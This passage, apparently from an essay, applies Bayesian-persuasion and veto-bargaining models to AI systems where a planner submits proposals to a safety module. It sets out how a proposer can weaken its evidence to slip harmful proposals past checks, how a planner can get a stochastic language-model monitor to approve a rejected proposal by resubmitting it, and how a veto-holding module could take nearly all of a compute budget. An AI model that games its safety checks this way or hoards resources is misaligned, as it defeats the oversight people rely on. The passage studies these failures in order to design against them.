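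Independent access to all the facts removes the problem, because the module can approve the 360 safe proposals and block the rest, but partial access may not remove it. Suppose the module has its own check that catches half of the harmful proposals and never flags a safe one. If the proposer keeps the same test, the number of harmful approvals falls from 40 to 20. But a proposer that accounts for the check can use a weaker test that lets through a third of the harmful proposals, or 80. The check catches 40 of these and the module approves the other 40, so it is no better off than it was without the check.

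A thorough check can help even if the module never runs it. Suppose the module can find out the truth about any proposal for 0.45 times the cost of a false block. With the original test, one in ten passing proposals is harmful, so a check saves 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 times that cost on average and is worth running. The check would catch every harmful proposal, so the proposer does better with a test just accurate enough that checking isn't worthwhile. At most 5% of the passing proposals can then be harmful, so the module approves about 19 harmful proposals instead of 40.

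This fits the general finding of Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, that the threat of independent learning hurts the party providing the evidence. They also find that the receiver can end up worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, find a similar problem when providing evidence takes resources. If checking takes fewer resources, the provider can disclose less and rely on the receivers to find out for themselves. Under some conditions, the receivers check more often but still know less than before. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* adds that more sources of evidence can also harm a receiver.

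A designer can avoid these reactions by not letting the proposer choose the tests. The system could run a fixed set of tests on every proposal and send all the results to the safety module. If only the proposer can run the tests, a stricter approval threshold helps. If the module required 99% confidence that a proposal was safe, the proposer could still get all 360 safe proposals approved, but only about four harmful ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver would get all the information if it could commit to taking the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remained. Software can make that commitment more easily than a judge can, but the module will then block everything if no test is accurate enough to remove all doubt.

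The calculation also assumes that the module has an accurate estimate of the share of proposals that are safe. If its estimate is 60% but the real share is 30%, it still approves every proposal that passes the original test, and 28% of those are harmful. The proposer's estimate can also be wrong. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If a proposer designs its test for a 60% share of safe proposals and the module correctly puts the share at 50%, a pass implies only an 86% chance that a proposal is safe. That is below the module's threshold for approval, so it blocks everything. A proposer that is unsure of the share therefore has a reason to provide better evidence.

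### When the veto-holder lets others propose

If a veto-holder also makes proposals, it can become too powerful. Suppose a safety module, a planner and a cost module divide a computing budget. A new division needs the votes of the safety module and at least one other member, and it then becomes the default for the next vote. The members look only at their immediate shares, and the safety module makes every proposal:

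| | Safety module | Planner | Cost module | Who votes with the safety module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| First vote | 65% | 35% | 0% | Planner |
| Second vote | 95% | 0% | 5% | Cost module |
| Third vote | 99% | 1% | 0% | Planner |

The safety module wins each vote by giving one member slightly more than it has now. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* finds that, in its model, the veto-holder eventually gets nearly everything, however patient the members are and however they divide the resources at the start.

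*Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) reaches a different conclusion with a similar model. Patient members with large enough initial shares can protect each other. In the example, the planner would reject the first offer because it could foresee that the cost module, left with nothing, would later vote against the planner for a small reward.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sethi and Verriest find that the veto-holder can take nearly everything if its chance of making each proposal is below a certain level. Above that level, the others may be able to form a lasting alliance against it. The veto-holder can therefore gain by letting others propose more often, because this can break up the alliance. Sethi and Verriest suggest that a monarch might share power with the nobility for this reason.

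Simple modules are more like the short-sighted members in the table, so a designer shouldn't rely on them to form such an alliance. A safer remedy is to restore the original division before each vote. The safety module could still win 69% by offering the planner 31%, but it couldn't start the next vote with that larger share.

The model is about dividing a fixed amount, so it applies to sharing computing time or battery power but not directly to judging whether a route is safe.

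### Which assumptions fit software

These papers model people and institutions, and none tests software modules. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion started by an economist new to AI alignment, raises a basic difficulty with applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to AI. The model needs a list of all possible states of the world, which may be practically impossible to write down. This is less of a problem for a narrow question, such as whether a proposal is safe or harmful under a written definition.

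The default affects a safety module's decision only if the module compares each proposal with what would happen without it. A blocking rule that weighs the losses from each kind of error makes this comparison, because a worse default increases the loss from a false block. If that loss rises from 1 to 50 while the loss from a missed harm stays at 1,000, the highest odds of harm the module accepts rise from 0.001 to 0.05, a probability of nearly 5%. A fixed threshold prevents this pressure on the module, but also prevents it from allowing for a dangerous default.

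A planner also doesn't need to understand the safety module to gain a proposer's advantage. If it generates 1,000 routes and submits them from fastest to slowest until the safety module approves one, it will end up with the fastest route the module accepts, much like the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Training a planner on past approvals can have a similar effect. Bundling can happen by accident if a planner always submits a complete plan and the safety module gives it a single score.

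In these models, a veto-holder's preferences stay the same, but a language model with a veto may give different verdicts on the same proposal. If it wrongly approves a certain harmful proposal 10% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, ten submissions will produce at least one approval 65% of the time. A planner that simply retries after every rejection could get the proposal approved this way. The system can prevent this by storing the first verdict and applying it whenever the planner submits the same proposal again.
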